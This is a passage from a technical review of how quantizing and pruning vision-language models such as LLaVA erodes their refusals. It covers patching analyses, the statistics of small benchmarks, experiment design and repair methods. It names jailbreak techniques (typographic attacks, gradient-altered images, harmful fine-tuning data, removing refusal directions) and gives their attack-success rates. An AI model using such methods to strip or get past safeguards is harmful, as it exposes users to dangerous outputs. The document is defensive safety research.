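| Pruned components | Number | Coherent refusal | Compliance | Incoherent output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector only | 1 | 35.8% | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| Highest-ranked | 30 | 32.5% | 65.4% | 2.1% |
| Random, average of ten trials | Apparently 30 | 32.6% | 65.2% | 2.2% |
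| All the others | 51 | 27.7% | 59.7% | 12.6% |

The experiment apparently left out the encoder. The highest-ranked group and the others add up to 81 components. The backbone accounts for 80 of these, with an attention block and a feed-forward block in each of its 40 layers, and the projector would be the 81st.

Refusal also falls as more components are pruned. The Wanda result at 50% in the earlier table (22.0% refusal, 22.0% incoherent output) continues this pattern, which suggests that the pruning there also included the backbone.

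Pruning the 30 highest-ranked components did no more damage than pruning 30 random ones. Elluru and colleagues infer that refusal is spread across many components. That may be right, but a random group of 30 would include about 11 of the highest-ranked components on average, so the two groups overlap. Pruning the other 51 components did the most damage, but that group was also larger.

### Why the projector ranks first but tolerates pruning

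The ranking comes from activation patching. The researchers ran the model on a harmless input, saved its activations, and inserted one component's saved activations while the model processed the harmful counterpart. Let d be the model's score for refusal words, such as "Sorry", minus its score for compliance words, such as "Sure". In its usual form, the patching score is

R = (d_patched − d_harmful) / (d_harmless − d_harmful)

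Suppose d is 3 on the harmful input, −1 on the harmless one and 1 after patching. Then R = (1 − 3) / (−1 − 3) = 0.5, so this component accounts for half the difference between the two runs.

The projector had the highest score, 0.461, followed by attention in layers 13 and 14 of the backbone, with 0.442 and 0.439. Surprisingly, pruning half the projector's weights still left refusal at 35.8%, higher than after random pruning.

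The make-up of VLMSafe-420 may explain the projector's score almost exactly. In the 226 text pairs, both inputs have the same image. LLaVA's projector receives only the image, so its output is the same in both runs and patching it changes nothing. The score for these pairs has to be 0. In the 150 image pairs, the question is the same and everything that differs passes through the projector. Patching its whole output turns the harmful run into the harmless one, so the score has to be 1. The same applies to the 44 typographic pairs, provided that both inputs in a pair have the same prompt. The average over all the pairs would then be

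(226 × 0 + 194 × 1) / 420 = 0.462

which is within 0.001 of the reported score. If the researchers averaged over the whole benchmark in this way, the projector's score mostly measures how many pairs differ in the image. A benchmark with only text pairs would give the projector a score of 0, and one with only image pairs would give it a score of 1, without any change to the model.

Unlike patching, pruning tests whether the projector still works with half its weights. The pruned projector still receives the harmful image and can pass most of its content to the backbone, whereas patching replaces that content with content from a different image. A component can therefore be essential for carrying information and still tolerate a lot of damage to its weights.

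The comparison with random pruning is also uneven, because 30 random components have about 150 times as many weights as the projector, going by the usual layer sizes for this model. The smaller damage from pruning the projector is therefore weak evidence of how sensitive it is per weight. Pruning it by half didn't destroy refusal overall, but the refusal rate combines all three kinds of input, so it could hide a large loss on the 44 typographic ones.

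### How much can 420 inputs show?

If two versions of a model have refusal rates p₁ and p₂ on n inputs each, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For rates of 39.0% and 33.9% on 420 inputs each, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 percentage points. The 5.1-point drop with NF4 is therefore only about 1.5 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from a drop of 11.6 points to an increase of 1.4. The 17-point drop with 50% pruning is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The projector's 3.2-point drop is about one standard error.

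This formula treats the two sets of inputs as unrelated, but both versions answered the same requests. The better calculation uses the number of requests on which they differ. If b requests lost their refusal and c gained one,

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If 42 requests lost their refusal after NF4 rounding and 21 gained one, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the net loss would be 5 points, or 2.7 standard errors. The NF4 result would be significant at the 5% level if fewer than about 29% of the labels changed. In Kaya's tests of text-only models with the start of a reply supplied, 4-bit rounding changed 8 to 19% of the labels. The NF4 drop could well be real, but the published percentages aren't enough to confirm it. The paper's first abstract emphasizes the sharp drop from pruning, while Elluru and colleagues' conference abstract attributes distinct losses to both methods.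 The claim about pruning has much stronger support than the claim about NF4.

No whole number of inputs out of 420 gives 33.9% or 22.0%. The researchers may have averaged several runs or excluded some outputs. If they excluded outputs, the real uncertainty would be larger than these figures suggest.

The typographic group is too small to analyze separately. With 44 inputs and a refusal rate near 50%, the standard error is 7.5 points for one version of the model and nearly 11 for the difference between two versions. Unless the two versions are compared input by input, even a drop of 20 points could be chance. The benchmark therefore can't show whether compression affects typographic jailbreaks differently from harmful text.

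### Pruning only the backbone in six models

The backbone half of the comparison has better evidence. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) pruned only the language backbone of six vision-language models and tested them on nearly 1,000 harmful inputs. They pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda, using safe images and safe instructions to choose which weights to remove. The attack success and general ability figures below are each averages over two benchmarks.

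| Model | Attack success, before → after | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% → 22.2% | 85.9 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% → 14.5% | 90.8 → 88.6 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.7% → 9.0% | 76.4 → 67.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Llama 3 | 12.9% → 17.7% | 75.9 → 70.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral | 14.7% → 17.6% | 70.2 → 65.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Vicuna | 15.3% → 18.1% | 71.1 → 65.0 |

Attack success rose in every model, by about 3 to 15 points. Qwen2.5-VL lost the least general ability but had the second-largest rise, so a developer relying on ordinary tests would have had little warning. The three LLaVA-NeXT models changed less but were also less safe to begin with. A safety classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe, so incoherent answers probably counted as safe. These figures may therefore understate the loss of coherent refusals.

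The researchers didn't prune the encoder because the backbone has 85 to 96% of the weights, so the study can't show whether pruning the encoder would have been better or worse.

For the encoder, the nearest equivalent is the experiment in which Bachu and colleagues took visual features from earlier encoder layers. Stopping an encoder early is a known way to save computation, so this is a kind of compression, though much more severe than rounding. The two studies used different requests and judges, and very different amounts of compression, so comparing their increases in attack success can't show which part matters more.

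Kundu and colleagues rounded only the backbone of LLaVA-1.6-13B, the model Elluru used in refusal tests, but they measured toxicity and bias instead of refusal. Shin and colleagues compressed the encoder, projector and backbone separately, in six configurations, but measured only ordinary performance and speed. Repeating their comparison with equal bit widths and a refusal test would provide much of the missing evidence.

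### How the matching rule can reverse the ranking

To compare the harm from compressing each part, researchers have to decide what counts as equal compression. They could give each part the same number of bits, save the same amount of memory, or accept the same loss of ordinary accuracy. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

The memory savings in this example are approximate figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The losses are invented.

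| What is compressed | Memory saved | Loss of ordinary accuracy | Loss of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 4-bit | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Encoder, 3-bit | 3.5% | 3 points | 7 points |
| Backbone, 4-bit | 72% | 3 points | 5 points |
| One or two of the backbone's 32 layers, 4-bit | 3% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |

When both are compressed to 4 bits, the backbone looks more dangerous to compress, because refusal falls by 5 points, compared with 2 for the encoder. The encoder looks worse if both versions must save 3% of the memory, because refusal then falls by 2 points, compared with 0.3 for the backbone. The encoder also looks worse if both must lose 3 points of ordinary accuracy, because refusal then falls by 7 points, compared with 5 for the backbone.

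Comparing the parts at equal bit width makes sense for an engineer choosing a format for each one. Comparing them at equal memory savings matters more to someone trying to fit a model onto a device, but this is hard to do with large models. Deleting LLaVA's encoder would save only about 4% of the memory, so no encoder setting can match the savings from a 4-bit backbone. Compressing the projector, which has 0.3% of the weights, would save even less. The comparison is more practical for small models such as InternVL3-1B, whose encoder has 304 million of the 938 million weights, or nearly a third.

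Matching the compressed models on accuracy loss comes closest to testing whether compression weakens refusal more than it weakens everything else, and it reflects what developers usually check. But the match depends heavily on which ordinary test researchers use. Captioning can depend on the encoder much more than question answering does, so researchers who matched on captions would compress the encoder less. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that quantizing a text-only model could weaken its safeguards while truthfulness stayed more stable, so a match on truthfulness would not guarantee a match on instruction-following or any other ability.

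Even a good match leaves the compression method to choose. Li, Yi and colleagues pruned half of Qwen2.5-VL's backbone weights with three methods:

| Method | General ability | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 90.8 | 1.9% |
| SNIP | 88.7 | 6.4% |
| Wanda | 88.6 | 14.5% |
| SparseGPT | 87.3 | 3.1% |

Pruning with SNIP and Wanda gives nearly the same sparsity and general ability, but attack success is 8 points higher with Wanda. Pruning with SparseGPT reduced general ability the most and safety the least. If researchers pruned the encoder with one method and the backbone with another, the choice of method could easily determine which appeared to do more harm.

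Pruning can also be designed to make a model safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) pruned only the language part of a vision-language model, at a ratio of 10%, and targeted weights associated with unsafe answers. Afterward, fewer than 2% of the model's answers were unsafe. A fair comparison of the vision and language parts therefore needs a method that doesn't use safety to select what to remove.

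Matching also affects Elluru's comparison between methods. NF4 rounding saves about 75% of the memory and had a refusal rate of 33.9%, while 30% pruning saves at most 30% and had a refusal rate of 31.7%. For the memory it saves, rounding looks clearly better in this model, LLaVA-1.6-13B. The study has no ordinary accuracy scores for the model, so we can't tell whether rounding would also be better at equal accuracy.

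### A fair experiment

A fair test could start from one model that refuses most harmful requests, including those with images, so that refusals have room to fall. Preferably, the model's developers would have continued safety training after connecting the encoder to the backbone. Elluru and colleagues list as a limitation that they tested safety only in models with a safety-trained decoder.

The encoder, projector and backbone can each be original or compressed, which gives eight versions of the model. Testing all eight shows whether damage to one part makes damage to another worse. If Δ is the change in refusal compared with the original, the interaction between the encoder and the backbone is

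I = Δ_both − Δ_encoder − Δ_backbone

Suppose the refusal rate falls by 2 points when only the encoder is compressed, by 6 when only the backbone is, and by 14 when both are. The separate drops add up to 8 points, so the interaction lowers refusal by another 6, which testing each part alone would miss. An interaction of this kind appeared in ordinary perception at 1 bit per weight.

Researchers should then test each part at several compression levels, such as 8, 4 and 3 bits. They could use the same results to compare refusal loss at equal bit width, equal memory and equal accuracy loss, without choosing one basis for comparison in advance. A ranking that held on all three would be convincing. If it changed, the report would have to specify which basis produced which ranking. Researchers could also test visual-token reduction, with random dropping as a control, as Wang and colleagues did.

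A fair test needs several compressed copies of each part, made with different methods or calibration samples, to show how much results vary within a part. When Kaya replaced the rounding error in Llama-3.2-3B with six random errors of the same size, compliance with jailbreaks changed by anywhere from −7.3 to +6.5 points. A comparison between one 4-bit encoder and one 4-bit backbone could therefore mostly reflect chance. Testing random errors matched in size to the real ones could also show whether a part is sensitive to any disturbance or only to particular rounding errors.

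The 8-bit versions also provide a useful noise baseline. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit models matched the original model's reply word for word on only 7 to 35% of the prompts, and 3 to 10% of the safety labels changed. But the labels changed in both directions, and the overall rates hardly moved. Counting changed answers would therefore have greatly overstated the harm from 8-bit compression, which was nearly harmless.

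The inputs need to separate the different routes that harm can take:

- harmful text with no image, a blank image and an ordinary photograph
- a harmful picture with a neutral request for instructions, rather than for a description
- a harmful request written inside the image

Each harmful input needs a harmless counterpart to reveal over-refusal. The blank image matters because Zhang and colleagues showed that attaching any image can change how readily a model refuses. For the pictures and written requests, the researchers should also ask each version of the model to name the object or copy out the text, so they can tell whether it stopped refusing or failed to see or read the input.

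A fair test should score coherent refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and incoherent output separately. People should check a sample, because the choice of judge can change the size of the result. Kaya's AI judge found harm in 21% of one model's replies when the start of the reply was supplied, while human labelling put the figure at 38%. Many of those replies were cut off at 128 tokens just as the model began to comply, so allowing longer answers would remove some of the disagreement.

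To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusal from 39% to 34%, researchers would need about 1,450 inputs per version if they ignored the pairing, or about 470 if they used it and 15% of the labels changed. Each kind of input would need its own sample of this size, so a sensible minimum would be 500 typographic requests instead of 44.

A test with four kinds of harmful input, 500 examples of each, and a harmless counterpart for every example would have 4,000 inputs. Running them through the original model and five copies of each of the seven compressed versions would produce 144,000 answers at one compression strength. The jailbreak benchmark *MMJailBench* already involved about 261,000 answers from 16 models, so a first comparison at a single strength is well within the scale of existing experiments.

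## Which parts should be protected, and how?

Developers can keep LLaVA-1.5-7B's whole vision pathway at 16 bits for about half a gigabyte of extra memory, so they can protect it without knowing how fragile it is. They need to be more selective about which parts of the language backbone they protect, because nearly all the memory savings come from compressing it.

### What protection costs

Rounding a weight from 16 bits to 4 reduces it from two bytes to half a byte, saving 1.5 bytes. These figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B are approximate and leave out the rounding ranges, which add a few percent to the size of the 4-bit versions.

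| Part | Weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language backbone | 6.7 billion | 13.4 GB | 3.4 GB | about 10 GB |
| Image encoder | 0.3 billion | 0.6 GB | 0.15 GB | 0.45 GB |
| Projector | 0.02 billion | 0.04 GB | 0.01 GB | 0.03 GB |

The weights take up about 3.5 GB when every part is at 4 bits. Keeping the encoder and projector at 16 bits raises this to about 4 GB, compared with 14 GB for the original model.

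Keeping the vision encoder at 16 bits also adds little time. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) timed LLaVA-OneVision-7B on a consumer graphics card in *MBQ*. The encoder took 11.2 milliseconds per image at 16 bits and 9.7 with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Generating one text token took more than 20 milliseconds, so users would hardly notice the difference.

In other models, the encoder holds a larger share of the weights, so protecting it takes relatively more memory. InternVL2-26B has an encoder of 6 billion weights and a backbone of 20 billion, so a 16-bit encoder takes up 9 GB more than a 4-bit one. In InternVL3-1B, where the encoder has nearly a third of the weights, keeping it at 16 bits roughly doubles the size of the compressed model, from 0.5 to 0.9 GB. An 8-bit encoder is a reasonable compromise for both models. In InternVL2-26B, it would take up only 3 GB more than a 4-bit one.

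Ordinary accuracy gives little reason to protect the encoder. When Li and colleagues compressed LLaVA-OneVision's encoder as well as its backbone, scores on two benchmarks stayed about the same or rose slightly. The reason to protect it is that nobody knows how compressing it affects refusal, and in most models leaving it uncompressed takes little extra memory.

### Keeping critical backbone weights at 16 bits

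Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tried to find the backbone weights that most need protection. Their method has four steps:

1. Run 128 examples from AdvBench through the model. For each weight, calculate the gradient, which measures how much the model's error changes when that weight changes slightly. The average squared gradient is the weight's safety sensitivity, I_safe.
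2. Do the same with ordinary instructions to get the weight's general sensitivity, I_gen.
3. Subtract one from the other: S = I_safe − β × I_gen, where β is normally 1. Add a similar score for fairness.
4. Keep the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

Suppose one weight has a safety sensitivity of 5 and a general sensitivity of 4, and another has 3 and 0.5. Subtracting general from safety sensitivity gives them safety scores of 1 and 2.5, so the second gets priority although the first matters more for safety. This method favours weights that matter specifically for safety, but it could leave out weights that both refusal and ordinary language depend on.

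The researchers tested three text-only models. These are some of the results, including the clearest cases of damage:

| Model and test | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, attack success on Do-Not-Answer | 5.4% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, attack success on HEx-PHI | 12.7% | 14.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers in English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers in Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
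| Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers in Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |

Protection reversed about 56% of the damage to Gemma on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that models should refuse. In the other rows, the protected model was safer than the original.

That is odd, because protection only keeps weights at their original values. The protected Llama differs from the original only in the 40% of weights that AWQ rounded, so the large gains in Korean and Arabic must come from rounding those weights. Rounding them may have made the model less able to comply with harmful requests. It may also have made the model refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous, which the safety tests didn't include. But the protected model did better than the original on AlpacaEval, which tests general helpfulness with ordinary instructions.

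The bigger problem is memory. In a backbone the size of LLaVA's, protection would have these costs:

| Weights kept at 16 bits | Average bits per weight | Backbone size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3.4 GB |
| 20% | 6.4 | 5.4 GB |
| 40% | 8.8 | 7.4 GB |
| 60% | 11.2 | 9.4 GB |

The whole backbone would take only 6.7 GB at 8 bits, and 8-bit rounding usually changes refusal very little, so protecting 60% of the weights is a poor choice. The method uses less memory than 8-bit rounding only if it protects less than a third of the weights, and the true limit is lower because recording which weights are protected also takes space.

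Al Hakim and colleagues also tried smaller shares on Llama-3.1-8B. With 20% protected, attack success was 4.8% on Do-Not-Answer and 6.7% on HEx-PHI, about as low as with 60%. But plain AWQ hadn't raised attack success on either test in this model, so the results don't show whether 20% would be enough for a model that had lost many of its refusals.

### Training the compressed model to refuse again

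Q-resafe, Chen and colleagues' repair method, changes the compressed weights instead of keeping the originals. The researchers give the original and quantized models the same prompts and treat the original's answer as the better one in each pair. They then train the quantized model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. They update only the weights with the highest safety scores, and recalculate those scores during training. They store the changes in the same low-bit format, so the repaired model should be about as small as before.

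For a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, the result depended on how many weights the training could update:

| Share of weights updated | Attack success | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

The original model's rate was 0.3%, so updating 60% of the weights repaired nearly all the damage. Rounding probably caused little of that damage, because the rate before the repair was almost the same as for QLoRA, which also fine-tunes the model on ordinary conversations. QLoRA's rate was 41.7% even at 8 bits. Q-resafe may therefore be mainly undoing the effects of fine-tuning, and this table gives little evidence of how well it undoes the effects of rounding.

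The repair also copies the original model's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the original vision-language model already answers typographic jailbreaks, the repair would use those harmful answers as the "better" examples. Developers would have to filter them out or use a safer model as the teacher.

Both Q-resafe and critical weight protection have results only for text models. Applying either to a vision-language model would mean including images in the examples that determine which weights matter.

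### Choosing the calibration samples

When the sample inputs used to set the rounding include images, visual tokens usually far outnumber text tokens, so a method that weights every token equally mostly reduces errors on visual tokens.

In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Li and colleagues found that the same small error mattered over ten times as much on a text token as on a visual token, judging by the gradients at one middle layer. Their method, MBQ, therefore chooses the settings that minimize

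g_visual × e_visual + g_text × e_text

where e is the rounding error on each kind of token and g is the average size of its gradient. Suppose one setting has errors of 10 on visual tokens and 4 on text, and another has 13 and 2. Without weighting, the first is better, with a total of 14 instead of 15. With gradients of 0.1 and 1, the totals are 5 and 3.3, so MBQ would choose the second.

Adding images to the calibration data without this weighting can help or do great harm. The table gives LLaVA-OneVision-7B's scores on SEED-Bench, a test of visual perception on which the original model scored 71.1. The second column starts from AWQ, and the third starts from SmoothQuant, which rounds activations as well as weights.

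| Calibration data | 3-bit weights | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 51.5 | 41.6 |
| Images with captions | 61.8 | 10.2 |
| Images with captions, weighted by MBQ | 66.4 | 64.4 |

*Rethinking Practical and Efficient Quantization Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (Shang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) selects individual tokens instead of weighting visual and text tokens as two groups. The method, TLQ, adds up the gradients at each token position over 128 captioned images and sets the activation scales using only the half of the positions with the largest totals. A visual token with a large gradient can therefore count for more than an unimportant word. TLQ also calibrates each layer on the output of the layers it has already rounded, so later layers can adjust to earlier errors. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, LLaVA-OneVision-7B averaged 60.8 on six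 benchmarks using TLQ and 59.9 using MBQ, compared with 64.9 for the original model. With 8-bit weights and activations, the two methods were about equal.

*SPEED-Q* (2025) trains the model while quantizing it, so that the encoder and the backbone can both adapt to the lower precision. It rounds the main weight matrices of both parts and uses about 680,000 training samples. But such training can weaken refusal even when the data is harmless. In Chen and colleagues' tests, another method that trains during quantization raised the attack success rate against Llama-2 from 0.3% to 16.9% at 4 bits, using ordinary conversations as training data.

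All three methods optimize for accuracy on ordinary tasks, and none of their reported benchmarks measures refusal. This could be a problem for typographic jailbreaks, where visual tokens carry the harmful request. If the gradients were the same as for captions, MBQ would give those tokens about a tenth of the weight of text tokens. A method designed for safety could measure gradients on harmful requests of all three kinds, using the original model's refusals as the target answers. It would also need ordinary images and harmless look-alikes, so that it didn't preserve refusal at the expense of everything else.

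The target answers must be refusals. Chen and colleagues found that a 4-bit Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 18.5% when AQLM, which fine-tunes the model during quantization, used ten ordinary examples, and 77.4% when it used ten harmful requests with harmful answers. A method that only sets rounding ranges should be less vulnerable because it doesn't train the model to imitate its samples.

### Spreading refusal across more of the backbone

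Another option is to make refusal less fragile before compression. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained four text-only models to refuse without the neurons those models had relied on most.

The researchers compared each neuron's activity on pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and ranked the neurons whose activity differed most. They disabled the top-ranked neurons and trained the rest of the model to prefer refusals over harmful answers. At regular intervals they disabled the next group, until all the identified neurons were off. They then switched them all back on, so the model could refuse using both the original neurons and whatever had replaced them.

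Disabling neurons gradually worked better than disabling them all at once, probably because the model still had some refusal behaviour to build on. Training used 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, plus 1,000 ordinary and harmless examples.

The first two result columns below show how harmful the answers are on average, from 0 to 1, after someone with access to the weights tries to remove refusal. The last column shows the average success rate of ten kinds of jailbreak prompt. Each cell gives the result before and after the training.

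| Model | Safety neurons pruned | Refusal direction removed | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

Some of the improvement came from the additional safety training alone. In Gemma, the same training lowered the first score from 0.71 to 0.52 with no neurons disabled, and to 0.50 with random neurons disabled. The full method lowered it to 0.23, so the choice of neurons seems to matter.

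The drawbacks were modest. The largest loss on any general benchmark was 3.7 points, and over-refusal stayed between 1% and 4%. The over-refusal result is slightly optimistic because the test prompts came from the same collection as some of the training examples. DPO also needs a second, frozen copy of the model in memory during training.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko didn't test compression, but their results are encouraging for pruning, which could remove some safety neurons and leave others to take over. The results are less informative about rounding, which changes both old and new neurons. Still, if the training makes the model refuse more decisively, reversing its decisions should take a larger rounding error.

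Spreading refusal across more weights would also make selective protection harder, because a developer would have to keep more of them at high precision. A developer who uses this training should probably choose a uniform compression method and test it, rather than use memory to protect the neurons that mattered most before it.

### Replacing visual features with a fixed list

*Q-MLLM* changes the vision pathway instead. It replaces each projected patch vector with the closest of 16,000 learned vectors, so the backbone receives visual tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much as it does for text. It also immediately refuses images that seem toxic.

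The version built like LLaVA-1.5-7B blocked far more attacks than LLaVA itself:

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Q-MLLM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 43.0% | 96.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 64.8% | 96.5% |
| Harmful text with an image altered without limit | 26.2% | 100% |

The third attack uses gradients to make many small changes to the image. A fixed list interferes with this because a small change usually leaves a patch matched to the same entry. The paper didn't test attacks that search without gradients.

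For typographic jailbreaks, the success rate may be high partly because the model can't read the request. The paper suggests that the fixed list makes harmful content in the image less faithful. That would stop the attack but also make the model worse at reading harmless documents. A reading test alongside the refusal test would show how much of the gain comes from poorer reading.

Accuracy on questions about which objects are present fell by about four to six points, while the score on a science test rose from 61.2 to 66.2. Training took about 3% longer, and producing each answer took about 4% longer. The system also wrongly flagged 3.6% of neutral images. Some of the images it was meant to flag show alcohol or cigarettes, and the test counted a refusal to describe them as a success, though many users would call that over-refusal.

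Because the immediate refusal depends on the encoder, this design makes the encoder more important to protect. The researchers ran all their safety tests at 32-bit precision, so developers would have to repeat them before using a compressed version.

### Is it enough to protect the known safety neurons?

Protecting a few known neurons would take almost no extra memory. The safety-neuron search found an average of 88 text safety neurons per model. In a backbone like LLaVA's, each feed-forward neuron has about 12,300 weights, so keeping 88 neurons at 16 bits would add about 1.6 megabytes to a 4-bit model.

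Protecting only the neurons whose ablation weakens refusal probably wouldn't be enough. It helps only if those neurons still work when the rest of the model is compressed, because their inputs come from quantized layers and later quantized layers have to turn their output into a refusal. Many refusals also survived the ablation, so much of the mechanism must lie elsewhere.

The other evidence also suggests that refusal is partly distributed. Pruning the components ranked most important for refusal in LLaVA-1.6-13B did no more damage than pruning random ones. In Q-resafe, updating the top 20% of weights removed about two-thirds of the harmful answers, but getting close to the original rate required updating 60%. That is far more than 88 neurons, though it doesn't directly measure how many weights support refusal, since training can build new ways to refuse.

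Finding the right neurons is also difficult. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko point out that current methods miss some safety neurons and wrongly select others, and that one neuron can have several functions. The problem is worse for requests with images, because the visual neurons identified in the safety-neuron search had almost no effect on new images. A developer therefore wouldn't know which ones to protect.

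Protecting known safety neurons still makes sense, as long as it doesn't replace testing the whole model. A better first step is to compress the model with several different methods and keep the copy that refuses most reliably. Kadadekar's results show how much 4-bit copies of the same model can differ, and switching formats takes no extra memory. If every 4-bit copy fails, the next options are an 8-bit backbone or a repair like Q-resafe.

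For visual-token reduction, the weights need no protection. The developer can choose a different reduction method or add a repair such as Safety-Aware Pruning.

### A release test for the compressed model

A release test only has to establish whether one compressed model is safe enough to replace the original, so it doesn't need to compare the effects of compressing the encoder and the backbone. The developer should test the exact version that users will get, including its cache precision and any token reduction, and run the original on the same inputs.

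| Input | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Harmful text with an ordinary photograph | More harmful answers, even though the image contains no evidence of harm |
| Harmful picture with a neutral request for instructions | Missed danger, or danger recognized but not refused |
| Harmful request written in the image | Misread words, or words read correctly and obeyed |
| A harmless counterpart of each | More refusals than before |

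For each kind of input, the developer should set a limit in advance on how much worse the compressed model may be. Suppose the limit is a rise of 5 percentage points in harmful answers, and there are 500 inputs. If 40 answers become harmful and 35 stop being harmful, the net rise is 1 point. The standard error for paired answers is about 1.7 points, so the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is 1 + 1.645 × 1.7, or about 3.8 points. The model passes because this upper end is below the limit. If 48 answers become harmful and 27 stop, the net rise is 4.2 points, which is still below the limit, but the model fails because the upper end is about 7.0 points.

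Each kind of input has to pass separately. A developer who has used the test to choose among several copies also needs fresh inputs for the final check, because the chosen copy may have scored best on the original inputs by luck.

Incoherent output needs its own category and its own limit, because it can make a broken model look either safe or unsafe. When Al Hakim and colleagues compressed Gemma-7B with SmoothQuant, two automatic scorers recorded attack success rates of 100%, even though the model produced only invalid or irrelevant text. Its score on ordinary instructions fell from 60.2% to 0.2%, so a basic quality test would have caught the problem.

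The test should cover the languages that the product supports. GPTQ lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers by 4.6 points in English but by 16.5 in Arabic. The test should also cover the sampling settings that users can change, which control how randomly the model picks each word. Uncompressed Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 0.3% of requests in Chen and colleagues' standard test, but changing these settings raised the rate to between 18% and 30%.

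If the model fails, the developer can return the encoder and projector to 16 bits and run the test again. This adds about half a gigabyte to a model like LLaVA-1.5-7B. If the model still fails, the next step is to compress the backbone differently.
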